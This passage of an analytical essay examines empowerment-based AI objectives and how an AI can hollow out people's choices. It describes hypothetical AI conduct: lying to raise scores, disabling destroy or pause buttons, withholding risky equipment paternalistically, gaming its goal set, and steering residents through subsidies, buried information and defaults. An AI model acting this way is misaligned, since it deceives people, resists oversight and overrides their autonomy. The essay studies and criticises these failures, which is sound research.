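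Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the wrong description can leave people unable to get anything they want. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. One set is a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. On each turn she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and her empowerment is 9 bits. The other set lets her go to any one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or to none, which makes 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment gives her the switches, so she can reach none of her goals.

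The mismatch grows with time. With thirty turns instead of three, their formulas give 90 bits for the switches and about 6.9 for the goals. This is a constructed case, and the theorem shows only that such cases exist. The researchers also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, so no control was worthless. Even there, empowerment and a score based on the attainability of her goals ranked only about four in five pairs of situations the same way. That may be good enough for a rough comparison, but an AI that searches hard for high scores is likely to find the cases where the two measures disagree.

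The formula also assumes that the person knows what her actions do. If someone shuffles the labels on the four buttons, the woman still has 2 bits, though she now walks into the cellar when she wants the garden. Cannell's more extreme example is that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right strings of characters into a computer. Nobody can feasibly work out those strings, but a naive calculation treats the money as within everyone's reach.

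### False beliefs that raise the score

Designers could fix this by computing empowerment from what the person thinks she can do and what she expects to happen as a result. Teaching her something useful would then raise her score, as it should. For example, if she learns that a grant would pay for nursing school, she gains an option she could not have used before.

False beliefs would also raise the score. In the hallway where every button opens the kitchen, suppose an assistant tells the woman that the buttons open four different rooms. Her score rises from 0 bits to 2, although the assistant has not changed the wiring. By inventing more rooms, the assistant could raise her score past the limit that the building sets for an honest assistant.

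She will discover the lie when she presses a button, so an assistant that needs her trust for years would do worse by lying. But the risk of discovery only discourages lies she is likely to test. The city's AI could tell the resident that she can still retrain as a surgeon at fifty, which might raise her score for decades without her ever checking. Designers could prevent this by having the score combine the actions she believes she can take with the consequences those actions would really have. The AI would then need an accurate model of both her beliefs and the world.

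### Other people in the same space

An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach goal squares, and boxes can block their way. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. One assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead. The other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where the bystander was disempowered.

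| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Helps with user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inference assistant had a higher, and therefore worse, rate than the empowerment assistant in all four conditions, though the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removed the noise. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the empowerment assistant had already allowed for those movements.

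The empowerment assistant also harmed the bystander in one layout, where it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant did not move it because doing so would not have helped the user.

The range of 27% to 96% is easy to misread because the paper counts any drop, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders might still produce drops in about half of the layouts, and several of the rates are close to that. The 96% rate is clear evidence of harm, but the 27% rate suggests that the bystander usually did at least as well as with a random assistant.

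Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 further layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that there is no obviously correct weighting. A city's AI would have to weigh hundreds of thousands of residents and would need to know what each of them can do.

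### Options that people want to spend

Du and colleagues found a different failure in Lunar Lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and focused on hovering. A lander can go in many directions from the air but not from the ground, so landing lowers the pilot's empowerment even though it is the goal.

People often give up options on purpose. A commenter on Cannell's essay mentions tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The resident does it too when she signs up for three years of nursing school. If she had asked for help with the application, an AI that resisted every loss of options might have found reasons for her to keep looking.

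Cannell replies that the game is too short. If the lander had limited fuel and the crew had years of work ahead on the surface, landing safely would leave them far more options than hovering until the fuel ran out. This is a fair answer for the lander, and probably for nursing school, but it works less well for someone who wants to spend her savings on a last long journey. She will have fewer options afterwards however far ahead the AI looks. The reader also asked how far ahead it should look. This matters because a short horizon would make the AI hover, while a very long one would make it always advise people to save.

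### Is empowerment almost all an AI needs?

Cannell's wider case rests on instrumental convergence, the observation that people with very different goals need many of the same means. Someone who wants to write operas and someone who wants to cure malaria both do better with health, money and knowledge. An AI could therefore give people power and let them decide how to use it, instead of doing the difficult job of learning human values in detail. He thinks this is also safer, because values change and an AI might lock in a mistaken version of them.

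Cannell argues that as a person gives more weight to the distant future, the plan that maximizes her power approaches the plan that maximizes whatever she values. He expects empowerment to resist Goodharting because it is the one proxy on which the plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge. The switchboard example is a problem for this argument, at least if empowerment means the formula, because a longer horizon widened the gap between the person's score and her goals. Power in the everyday sense may well converge with what people want, but designers would need a way to measure it.

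Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). People want fun, beauty and friendship for their own sake, and power is valuable because they can use it to get such things. An AI that valued only their power would oppose their giving up any of it for these things, and would have a reason to stop them from wanting to. Byrnes imagines an AI that sets up smart contracts that coordinate people better than trust does, and then removes their feelings of trust and friendship. He would call the result bad even if it left people more empowered. Similarly, if the resident wants an easy job and long free evenings, an AI that always aims to make her powerful later will never find the right time for her to relax.

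Cannell answered, in notes inside Byrnes's essay, that an AI that aims to maximize human empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to influence how people spent that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this goal avoids the specific problem, though the AI would still have a reason to discourage spending before 2048. For the general case, Cannell would have the AI learn what people want in the short term and how they weigh the present against the future, and rely on empowerment only for the long term. This is why his title says "almost". He also argues that much of what people find fun, including most video games, appeals to a drive for empowerment, so an empowering AI would have little reason to remove it.

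The amendment makes the proposal less attractive, because the AI must again learn what people want. Cannell believes short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones. Byrnes suspects that a good enough model of what people want would make the empowerment goal unnecessary or even harmful, since an AI aiming at human flourishing would empower people anyway as a means to it. No experiment has settled this, and the gridworld and coding studies cannot, because nobody in them had to choose between gaining power and enjoying it.

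Cannell expects an empowering AI to influence what people want. He writes that "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" would be an easy gain, and that later changes to people's minds would probably be in their long-term interest. Suppose the city's AI persuaded the resident to give up her free evenings for a career that gave her more money and influence. Her empowerment would rise, and by then she might agree that the AI had been right to persuade her.

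## Is it better to measure how many goals a person could reach?

The woman with seven useless switches could have 9 bits of empowerment without being able to reach any of her goals because the formula for empowerment doesn't include goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham include goals in an objective for an AI that never guesses what anybody wants. The AI considers every goal a person might have, estimates how likely they would be to attain each one if they tried, and combines the estimates into a score, first for that person, then for everyone, then for the future.

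Heitzig and Potham's work is theoretical. They prove which formulas follow from which assumptions, then calculate what an AI would do in toy models with very few people and choices.

### From one goal to one person's power

A goal here is a set of situations in which the person has what she wants. "Be a nurse" is the set of all situations where the resident works as a nurse. Her capability for a goal g in situation s is

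C_g(s) = 1 if the goal already holds,
C_g(s) = 0 if events have ended without it,
C_g(s) = γ × (the expected value of C_g in the next situation) otherwise.

A person's capability for a goal is the probability that she attains it, multiplied by a factor γ for every step she has to wait. If she had an 80% chance of becoming a nurse in exactly three years and γ were 0.95 a year, her capability would be about 0.69. The formula is based on six axioms, which require, among other things, that capability depend only on how likely the possible courses of events are and that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. The axioms leave part of the formula open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest version for pragmatic reasons.

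The expected value depends on what the AI does, what other people do, and what the person would do if she had that goal, including her mistakes. Empowerment doesn't account for mistakes, so the woman in the hallway with shuffled labels still has 2 bits of empowerment, even though her capability for the garden is 0.

Her individual power, or goal-attainment power, combines all the goals:

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

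Seven axioms lead to this formula. Relabelling the goals or adding one she cannot reach does not change her power. More capability for any goal means more power. If two situations give her the same capability for some goal, that goal does not affect which situation ranks higher. Delaying all goals equally never reverses a ranking. If her life splits into two unconnected parts, her power is the sum of her power in each. Under the last axiom, a preference for reliability, her power rises when capability moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach.

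The exponent ζ sets the strength of that preference and must be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, she gets log₂ 2 = 1 bit from two jobs she can certainly have. She gets log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits from four jobs with a 50% chance each.

This measure scores the switchboard correctly. It gives 2 bits to four goals she can certainly reach, and the lowest possible score to a board that leaves every goal out of reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a group that includes Heitzig, also compared it with a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a control panel delivers whichever of two goals she pursues 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. Someone then swaps the wires, so she always gets the wrong goal or nothing. The observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal in both cases, but her individual power falls sharply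 after the swap. They prove that high individual power guarantees a minimum amount of this information, but that no amount of the information guarantees any power.

But when a person is certain to reach any goal she picks, her individual power is just the logarithm of the number of goals. Because this measure treats all goals alike, it again depends on counting options, which requires deciding what counts as a single option.

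### The best length for a menu

Human error is what keeps the count from growing without limit. In the menu model, the AI chooses how many options k to offer, and each option fulfils a different goal. The person tends to choose the option she wants, but sometimes slips. Her chance of getting it right is

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one (e³ ≈ 20.1). A longer menu contains more wrong options, so she errs more often.

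Ignoring delay, her power is log₂ (k × p^ζ). One more option raises the logarithm of k at a rate of 1/k, while the extra errors lower the other term at a rate of ζ/(e^β + k − 1). The two balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best menu has

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

| Options | Chance she gets the one she wants | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
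|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 364 | 5% | 0 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | −3.6 | 12.3 |

A menu of 364 options is worth no more than having no choice at all. (Scores can be negative here only because the example omits the full framework's rule that every situation must satisfy at least one possible goal.) The city's AI would therefore choose the five real jobs over the list of 5,000 warehouse jobs, even if it treated every vest colour as a separate goal.

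But it would go wrong on a smaller scale. If each start time is a separate goal, 19 warehouse shifts score 2.4 bits and the five real jobs score 1.8, so the AI would replace the real jobs with the shifts. The highest-scoring menu also leaves her with the wrong job 47% of the time. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the menu to nine or ten options and raises her success rate to about 70%, so the choice of ζ, which looks technical, affects how often people may end up with something they didn't want. The way errors grow with the menu is also an assumption about people, and it would not hold for someone who can search a long list by typing "nurse".

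Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of possible goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variants than others. They suggest removing the designers' discretion by making every possible state of the world a goal. In a world of branching histories, this brings back the switchboard problem. Three turns with seven switches produce 585 histories, counting unfinished ones, and a person who never errs would score about 9.2 bits. The controls that let her reach her four real goals produce at most 28 histories, or less than 5 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that an AI maximizing this kind of power can game the choice of its goal set, and they announce a separate manuscript on this failure and a possible fix.

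### Other people, later years and risk

An AI that serves a city has to combine the residents' scores. Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h. Everyone counts alike, and more power for anyone raises the total. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it too. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, because the measure is meant to track disempowerment. Some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful neighbour makes up for them.

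Each person adds a penalty to the sum. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits, ½ for someone with 1 bit, and about a thousandth for someone with 10 bits. The AI therefore gains a lot by helping the weakest and almost nothing by helping the strongest. If it had money to divide, and each pound bought the same amount of power, it would split the money equally. It would concentrate the money in one person's hands only if power grew very steeply with wealth.

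Heitzig and Potham wanted the formula to protect a person's last real choice. They prove that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 cannot be offset by any gains to k others who have 1 bit each, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), sets ξ = 1, which protects a person against gains to one neighbour, but not to two. Suppose three residents have two options each, for a total penalty of 1.5. If the AI takes away one resident's choice and gives the other two five options each, the penalty falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, and the AI's score rises. Protecting everyone in a city of 300,000 people with two options each would require ξ to be at least 18.2, and the AI would then attend to almost nobody except the least powerful.

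The final step covers the future and its uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) × 2^(−η P(u)))^ρ]

Here t is the present, u runs over present and future times, and E is the average over the ways events might go. The factor γ_r sets how much the AI cares about later years. A larger η makes it prefer steady power to power that swings between high and low. If η = 1 and we ignore discounting, two years at 2 bits carry a total penalty of ½, while a year at 0 bits followed by a year at 4 bits carries a total of 1 1/16. A larger ρ makes the AI more averse to risk. Even at ρ = 1, an even gamble between 0 and 4 bits is worth only about 0.9 bits, although its average is 2.

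The axioms are less decisive at this stage. They require the AI to prefer power sooner rather than later and to rank futures consistently, but they allow a plain average, or even a formula that favours uneven power. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious form because they want the AI to even out power and reduce uncertainty, which is a reasonable value judgement but doesn't follow from the axioms.

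### Asking twice, making promises and staying switched on

Suppose a person orders the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the AI acts on the first order, she gets what she wants 90% of the time. If it waits for two matching orders and starts again whenever they differ, she eventually gets what she wants about 99% of the time, but with some delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, her capability is 0.891 with one round, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three, so the best policy is an order plus one confirmation. An AI maximizing empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because its formula doesn't account for mistakes. The best number of rounds depends on how delays are discounted, and it was three in the 2025 version, which discounted them slightly differently.

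Confirmation is also relevant to the copilot that hovered instead of landing. Heitzig and Potham argue that the AI will eventually obey even an irreversible order, because if it never did, the person could not reach the goal that depends on the order, and so would have less power now. This works in their example because the AI commits to a number of confirmation rounds before the order comes. Without that commitment, the AI compares only the situations that follow each action. If it expects to obey later, waiting once more keeps the person's options open with little downside. The same will be true next time, so the AI may never obey.

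Binding promises are also valuable because they let people know what their choices will do. Suppose a person has two buttons and an AI can do two tasks. If the AI labels each button with a task and commits to the labels, a person who reads them has 1 bit of power. If it ignores the buttons and always does the same task, she has 0 bits. If it secretly assigns a task to each button, she has to guess, gets each result half the time, and has −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that for one perfectly rational person, the AI does at least as well by committing in advance to whatever it would have done anyway. Real policies are too complicated to fit on a label, so an AI with a few buttons would choose the few behaviors that together serve the widest range of goals. The resident who wants to keep bees on a rooftop would have to press whichever button came closest. Heitzig and Potham also expect the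 AI to follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, since people can plan better around conduct they already expect.

Whether people can switch the AI off depends on how much they need it. In a toy model, a working pause button adds 1 bit to a person's power, and so does a button that destroys the AI, but destroying the AI ends its help permanently, while pausing only interrupts it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, unless the person is too likely to press it. In their simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI leaves the pause button working if she would press it on fewer than about 1 in 11 steps.

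That threshold looks far too high. In the proof, the penalty for having y bits shrinks like y^(−ξη), but in the paper's general formula it shrinks like 2^(−ξηy), which is much faster. If we use the general formula with ξ = η = 1, the AI keeps the pause button only if the chance of a press is below 1/(γ_r × (2^d − 1)), where d is the number of bits its help is worth. With γ_r = 0.99, the limit is about 1 in 7 for 3 bits of help and about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits. The general conclusion still holds, but an AI that people rely on heavily would keep the button only if they were very unlikely to press it, so people would lose the power to stop the AI as they came to depend on it.

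As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupted at any step. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another, which others might find alarming. Suppose a river is rising and a street needs sixty volunteers to fill sandbags. If the residents knew that a third of their neighbours would stay at home, many more would stay at home too. The AI tells each of them that nearly everybody is coming, so enough people turn up and the street stays dry. Afterwards they can all reach more of their goals than if they had known the truth.

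The lie about the four rooms in the hallway only raised a badly designed score, whereas this one really does let people do more, as the measure indicates. It still distorts autonomy, because each resident decided what to do based on a false picture that the AI had given them. Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the AI predicts. That would discourage such lies, but the AI could still tell one if the gain in power outweighed the penalty. The penalty also wouldn't cover false beliefs about anything other than people's behavior.

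The AI might also gain more power than the people it helps. If it does scientific research and shares everything it learns, it will still understand some results that nobody else can use. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem when human power rises as well. For autonomy, it seems defensible only as long as people could carry on without the AI or replace it. If they lose that ability, their measured individual power won't reflect the loss, because the formula counts every goal the AI is expected to help them reach. If the pause button were also disabled, the residents would be very capable but entirely dependent on the AI continuing to behave well.

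Finally, the AI will give a person the means to harm herself only if it thinks she most probably won't, and it is stricter about the means to harm others. Heitzig and Potham count this caution among the desirable effects. Refusing someone a weapon is easy to defend because it protects other people's autonomy. Refusing her the means to harm herself is harder to defend, because self-harm here includes any risk that might take away her later options. Suppose a resident has four options and wants climbing equipment, which would give her a fifth. With ξ = η = ρ = 1 and γ_r = 0.99 a year, the AI would prefer to withhold the equipment if climbing carried a yearly risk above roughly 1 in 1,500 of ending all her choices. Many adults knowingly accept risks of that size for something they love. Overruling them to protect their future options would be a well-meant distortion of the value of autonomy.

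Heitzig and Potham list other effects too, including redistribution of power between people and an AI that sometimes refuses to be paused. They think all of these occur only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. That defence works only if the measure captures everything that matters about power, which they themselves doubt.

### Why the AI should maximize only softly

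They write that their metrics will "almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, which an AI pushing for the highest possible score might drive to very bad values. The AI's model of the world will contain errors as well. So they propose soft maximization, in which the AI favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the best. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

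2^(β_r × Q)

where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects after the action. If β_r is 0, it acts at random, and as β_r grows, it approaches full maximization. At β_r = 5, an action worth 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely, and one worth a tenth of a bit more is only 1.4 times as likely. Small differences, which may be mere errors in the measure, therefore have little influence.

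A soft maximizer sometimes does things that it expects to disempower people. If one action is 1 bit better than each of 1,000 others, an AI with β_r = 5 picks it only about 3% of the time. Heitzig and Potham also proved their results about promises and pause buttons for an AI that fully maximizes, not for the soft maximizer they recommend. A soft maximizer would probably behave similarly most of the time, but it would occasionally disable the pause button when it shouldn't.

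They also mention a use of the measure that relies less on its accuracy. The AI could help its user in some ordinary way, but take only actions that should keep long-term human power at least at its present level.

The 2025 version includes a small experiment with β_r = 5. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid, and the robot, which didn't know where the person wanted to go, treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce sensible help without knowledge of the person's goal. The grid had only one person, so the experiment did not test fairness or false beliefs. It also gave the robot no easy way to raise its score without helping. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on larger systems and empirical tests, which does not appear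 to have come out by early December 2026. They say the approach most needs thorough criticism from independent researchers. The closest thing to a critique so far comes from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who do not claim that this measure, or either of the two they compare it with, is a safe objective on its own.

### The parts of autonomy it leaves out

The measure handles effective choice best of the three parts of autonomy, because it accounts for mistakes, ignorance and unkept promises. But it captures only whether a person would get what she wanted. If the pensioner's son had worked out which of the three flats she preferred by watching which brochures she lingered over, she would have about 1.6 bits of goal-attainment power without making a decision.

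The measure does not depend on whether the resident's preferences are her own. One advantage is that an AI scored this way, unlike one scored on satisfied wants, gains nothing by changing her goal, because its score covers all possible goals equally. For the same reason, it loses nothing if it changes her goal as a by-product of something else. The father who turned his son against music could leave the son's score unchanged, since the boy could still have studied music if he had wanted to.

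The AI does have a reason to change how people decide. Heitzig and Potham note that if a person's reliability β varies with her situation, the AI will prefer situations where β is higher. In the menu model, raising β from 3 to 4 increases the best menu from 19 options to about 54 and her power from 2.4 bits to 3.8. Teaching her to weigh evidence would raise β, but making her more single-minded and less likely to change her mind halfway through might also raise it.

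Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives those goals more weight. The AI would become more useful and stop treating a 7:12 start as equal to a career in nursing. But its score would then depend on what people seem to want, and it could raise that score by steering them towards goals they can easily reach.

Real options do better under this measure, but it doesn't account for what a person would have to give up to pursue them. The AI calculates the resident's capability for nursing by assuming that she pursues only that goal. If she could pay for the training only by selling her flat and sleeping in her car for three years, nursing would still count as a goal she can reach.

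## How can a choice stay open in form and lose its substance?

Designers who distrust elaborate formulas might give the city's AI a simpler rule: never remove an option, and never decide anything for a resident without her consent. Hospitals and banks work under similar rules, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at what residents are allowed to do and what they have signed.

The rule protects formal choice, which exists as long as nothing forbids or blocks the alternatives. A choice is substantive only if the alternatives are also acceptable, understood and affordable, and the outcome depends on what the person picks. An AI with no other aims would have little reason to exploit the difference, but the city's AI also has to fill vacancies and balance a budget. If a resident taking one job rather than another would help it do so, it has a reason to get her consent with as little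 effort and money as possible.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a person's options to doors. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) points out that someone who wants to keep you from going through a door can lock it, jam it or hide it. The designers' rule forbids only locks. Suppose the resident wants to train as a nurse, but the AI's other scores would rise if she became a bookkeeper instead.

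### Making refusal expensive

An AI could leave five real jobs open to a woman but make four of them unacceptable by moving its wage subsidies to bookkeeping. Nursing, teaching, carpentry and bus driving would then pay less than her rent, so she would sign the bookkeeping contract. An inspector would still find five open jobs and her signature.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes freedom from voluntariness. According to Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, she counts a person as free to do something if nothing prevents it, but counts an act as non-voluntary if the person does it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. In Olsaretti's best-known example, a woman lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave but stays because she would die on the way, so her staying is not voluntary. Another woman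 lives behind an electric fence in a city that has everything she wants. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily. Under the designers' rule, the desert city would pass and the fenced city would fail.

Under this definition, whether a choice is voluntary depends on the reason for it. If the resident had always wanted to keep accounts, she would take the job voluntarily however bad the others were. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the list of jobs alone whether she chose voluntarily.

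*Dominating Risk Impositions* quotes Joseph Raz's three conditions for an autonomous life: a person must use her rational faculties to choose her life, have adequate options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Raz explained "adequate" with two thought experiments. In the first, a man in a pit has enough food to live on and spends his days choosing whether to eat now or later, sleep or stay awake, and scratch his left ear or leave it alone. Wall takes these to be options that the man himself would not think worth pursuing. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Her choices matter, since a mistake could kill her, but she never gets to think about anything except staying alive. Neither leads an autonomous life. Raz concluded that people need a variety of options, some with lasting consequences and some without, and that the need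 to protect the life they have should not dominate most of their choices.

An AI could deprive a person of meaningful choice without forbidding any option. It could let her choose her desk, lunch hour and screen colour, but decide larger matters for her by making every option but one hopeless. Or it could arrange her finances so that taking any job but one would put her at serious risk of eviction.

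Wall argues that whether other people or natural obstacles limit someone's options makes less difference to the value of those options than philosophers commonly suppose. His argument weakens a defence the city might offer, that the labour market lowered the wages and the AI merely declined to prevent it, because the resident cannot pay her rent as a nurse whether the market or the AI lowered her wages.

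The AI could also leave the jobs as they are and make it harder to apply for some of them. If the application for nursing school has 14 steps and one applicant in ten gives up at each, only about 23% will finish, while applying for a bookkeeping post takes one tap. Nursing is still an acceptable option, but choosing it now takes more time and patience than the resident has. The AI could also make one option riskier. It might guarantee bookkeepers their jobs for ten years while reserving the right to cancel a nursing course halfway through. *Dominating Risk Impositions* discusses John Oberdiek's view that imposing a risk on someone amounts to claiming authority over the range of options that makes up her autonomy. On that view, the resident loses something as soon as the AI reserves the right to cancel, even if it never cancels a course.

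The AI can also make refusal harder over a longer period, by giving people help that they are glad to have and come to depend on. Suppose the resident accepts a cheap flat in her first year, childcare in her second, and a loan for her mother's operation in her third. Each offer improves her life, and she accepts it freely. By the sixth year, all three depend on her keeping a job that the AI has approved, so she would lose them all if she refused the next posting. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a work of political theory about superintelligent systems in government, describes the same process in legislatures. A legislature sees that the system has done well in one domain and hands it another through ordinary constitutional procedures. Each transfer has democratic approval, but the legislature still ends up with little authority of its own.

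The AI might instead make the option it favours more attractive, for example with a signing bonus of two months' pay that expires at midnight. Wall calls such options enticing. People tend to take them, and can end up making choices they would have rejected in advance. Adding an enticing option can therefore set back a person's autonomy while giving her more options. Designers cannot simply ban enticing options, though, because people also have an interest in revising their plans when something new and better turns up.

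### Controlling what she knows

The AI can hide an option without lying. It can truthfully tell the resident that three in ten nursing students drop out, and mention on page 40 of an appendix that a grant would cover her fees. She then signs a statement that she has received full information. Her alternatives are acceptable and affordable, but she doesn't understand them. Adding thousands of warehouse shifts to her list would have much the same effect.

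A satisfaction survey would miss the problem. Wall distinguishes how worthwhile a person's options seem to her from how worthwhile they really are, and thinks both affect the quality of her choice. The resident may be content with options that look good to her only because she has never heard of the grant.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the moral failures of AI systems meant to assist people, defines domination in a way that covers both hidden and spoiled options. One agent dominates another if it has enough power over her information, her circumstances or anything else that affects her choice to make her choose what it wants, regardless of how that option relates to her own values. This suggests testing whether the resident would have become a bookkeeper whatever she valued, if that had suited the city's AI. Designers could run this test in a simulation of the system, although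 the result would be only as reliable as the simulation of the resident.

### Defaults and the test of cheap refusal

Suppose the AI sends a woman a letter saying she will start as a bookkeeper on 1 April unless she objects by 1 March. Every other job stays open, she knows about all of them, and objecting takes one click. The outcome still depends on her in the sense that a click would change it. But if she does nothing, the AI has made the choice for her.

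Governments and companies have long used such defaults, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein built a theory of public policy around them in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. They call the approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what is supposed to be good for them but lets them refuse.

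Defaults can change behavior a great deal. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Among those employees, 86% participated, compared with 49% of similar colleagues who had joined earlier and had to sign up. Most of the automatically enrolled participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect, about two thirds of a standard deviation, though results varied widely between studies. The effects can also fade. James Choi and colleagues (2024) followed nine pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving in the long run by only 0.6% of income, partly because people withdraw the money when they change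 jobs.

Critics of nudging argue that making a nudge easy to refuse protects only the form of a choice. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) accept that a nudge leaves people's alternatives almost untouched, but object that it reduces their control over their own deliberation when it exploits flaws in how they decide instead of giving them reasons. Riccardo Rebonato distinguishes being nominally able to reverse a choice from being able to do so in practice. If a default works because of inertia, the same inertia will stop many people from opting out, however easy opting out appears.

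Thaler and Sunstein reply that some arrangement of choices is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a pension plan has to do something with employees who never fill in the form. They are right, so designers cannot be expected to influence nobody, but this does not show that all arrangements are equally respectful. A company can require each employee to decide, as some pension plans do, choose the default that most people say they want, or choose the default that earns it the most money.

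The test of whether a choice is easy to refuse was written for a human planner who sets one default for everybody. An AI that manages someone's whole life could pass it on each of thousands of choices, even if refusing them all would be hard. Suppose the city's AI proposes one change a day to the resident's schedule, and each takes ten minutes to decline. Declining every change would take her about 61 hours a year. The AI could also learn which wording and time of day make her least likely to object.

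A better test would compare what happens under different defaults. Suppose 90% of residents become bookkeepers when the AI fills in bookkeeping on the letter, and 90% of similar residents become nurses when it fills in nursing. Then at least 80% would take either job, depending on which one the AI had filled in. A rate that high is good evidence that the default is determining the choice, however easy or hard it is to refuse.

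### Help that settles the outcome

The most direct way to make a choice meaningless is to give the person the same outcome whatever she picks. The AI could offer the resident a post at the hospital or the school, then assign her to the accounts office at whichever she chooses. Wall considers a person who deliberates over several options and chooses the best, when only that one was ever available. She gets what she chose, but on learning the truth she would still judge that her choice had lacked something, because autonomy depends partly on what she could have done had she decided differently.

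An AI acting out of kindness can also leave a choice open in form but without substance. In his essay *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human helpers cannot predict someone's life in detail, so they leave that person plenty to determine. A far more capable helper might leave nothing, because it would already have exploited every connection between the person's actions and the results they want.

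Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves. By one measure, you did 99.975% of the work. But if the AI had forecast that you would do nothing, it would have given you the full $1,000,000. The table compares this policy with a flat gift.

| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 |
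|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If an AI tops up your money to a target, you end up with the same total however much you earn below that target, whereas if it gives you a flat gift, every dollar you earn adds to the total. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI giving the flat gift helps more and yet constrains your life less.

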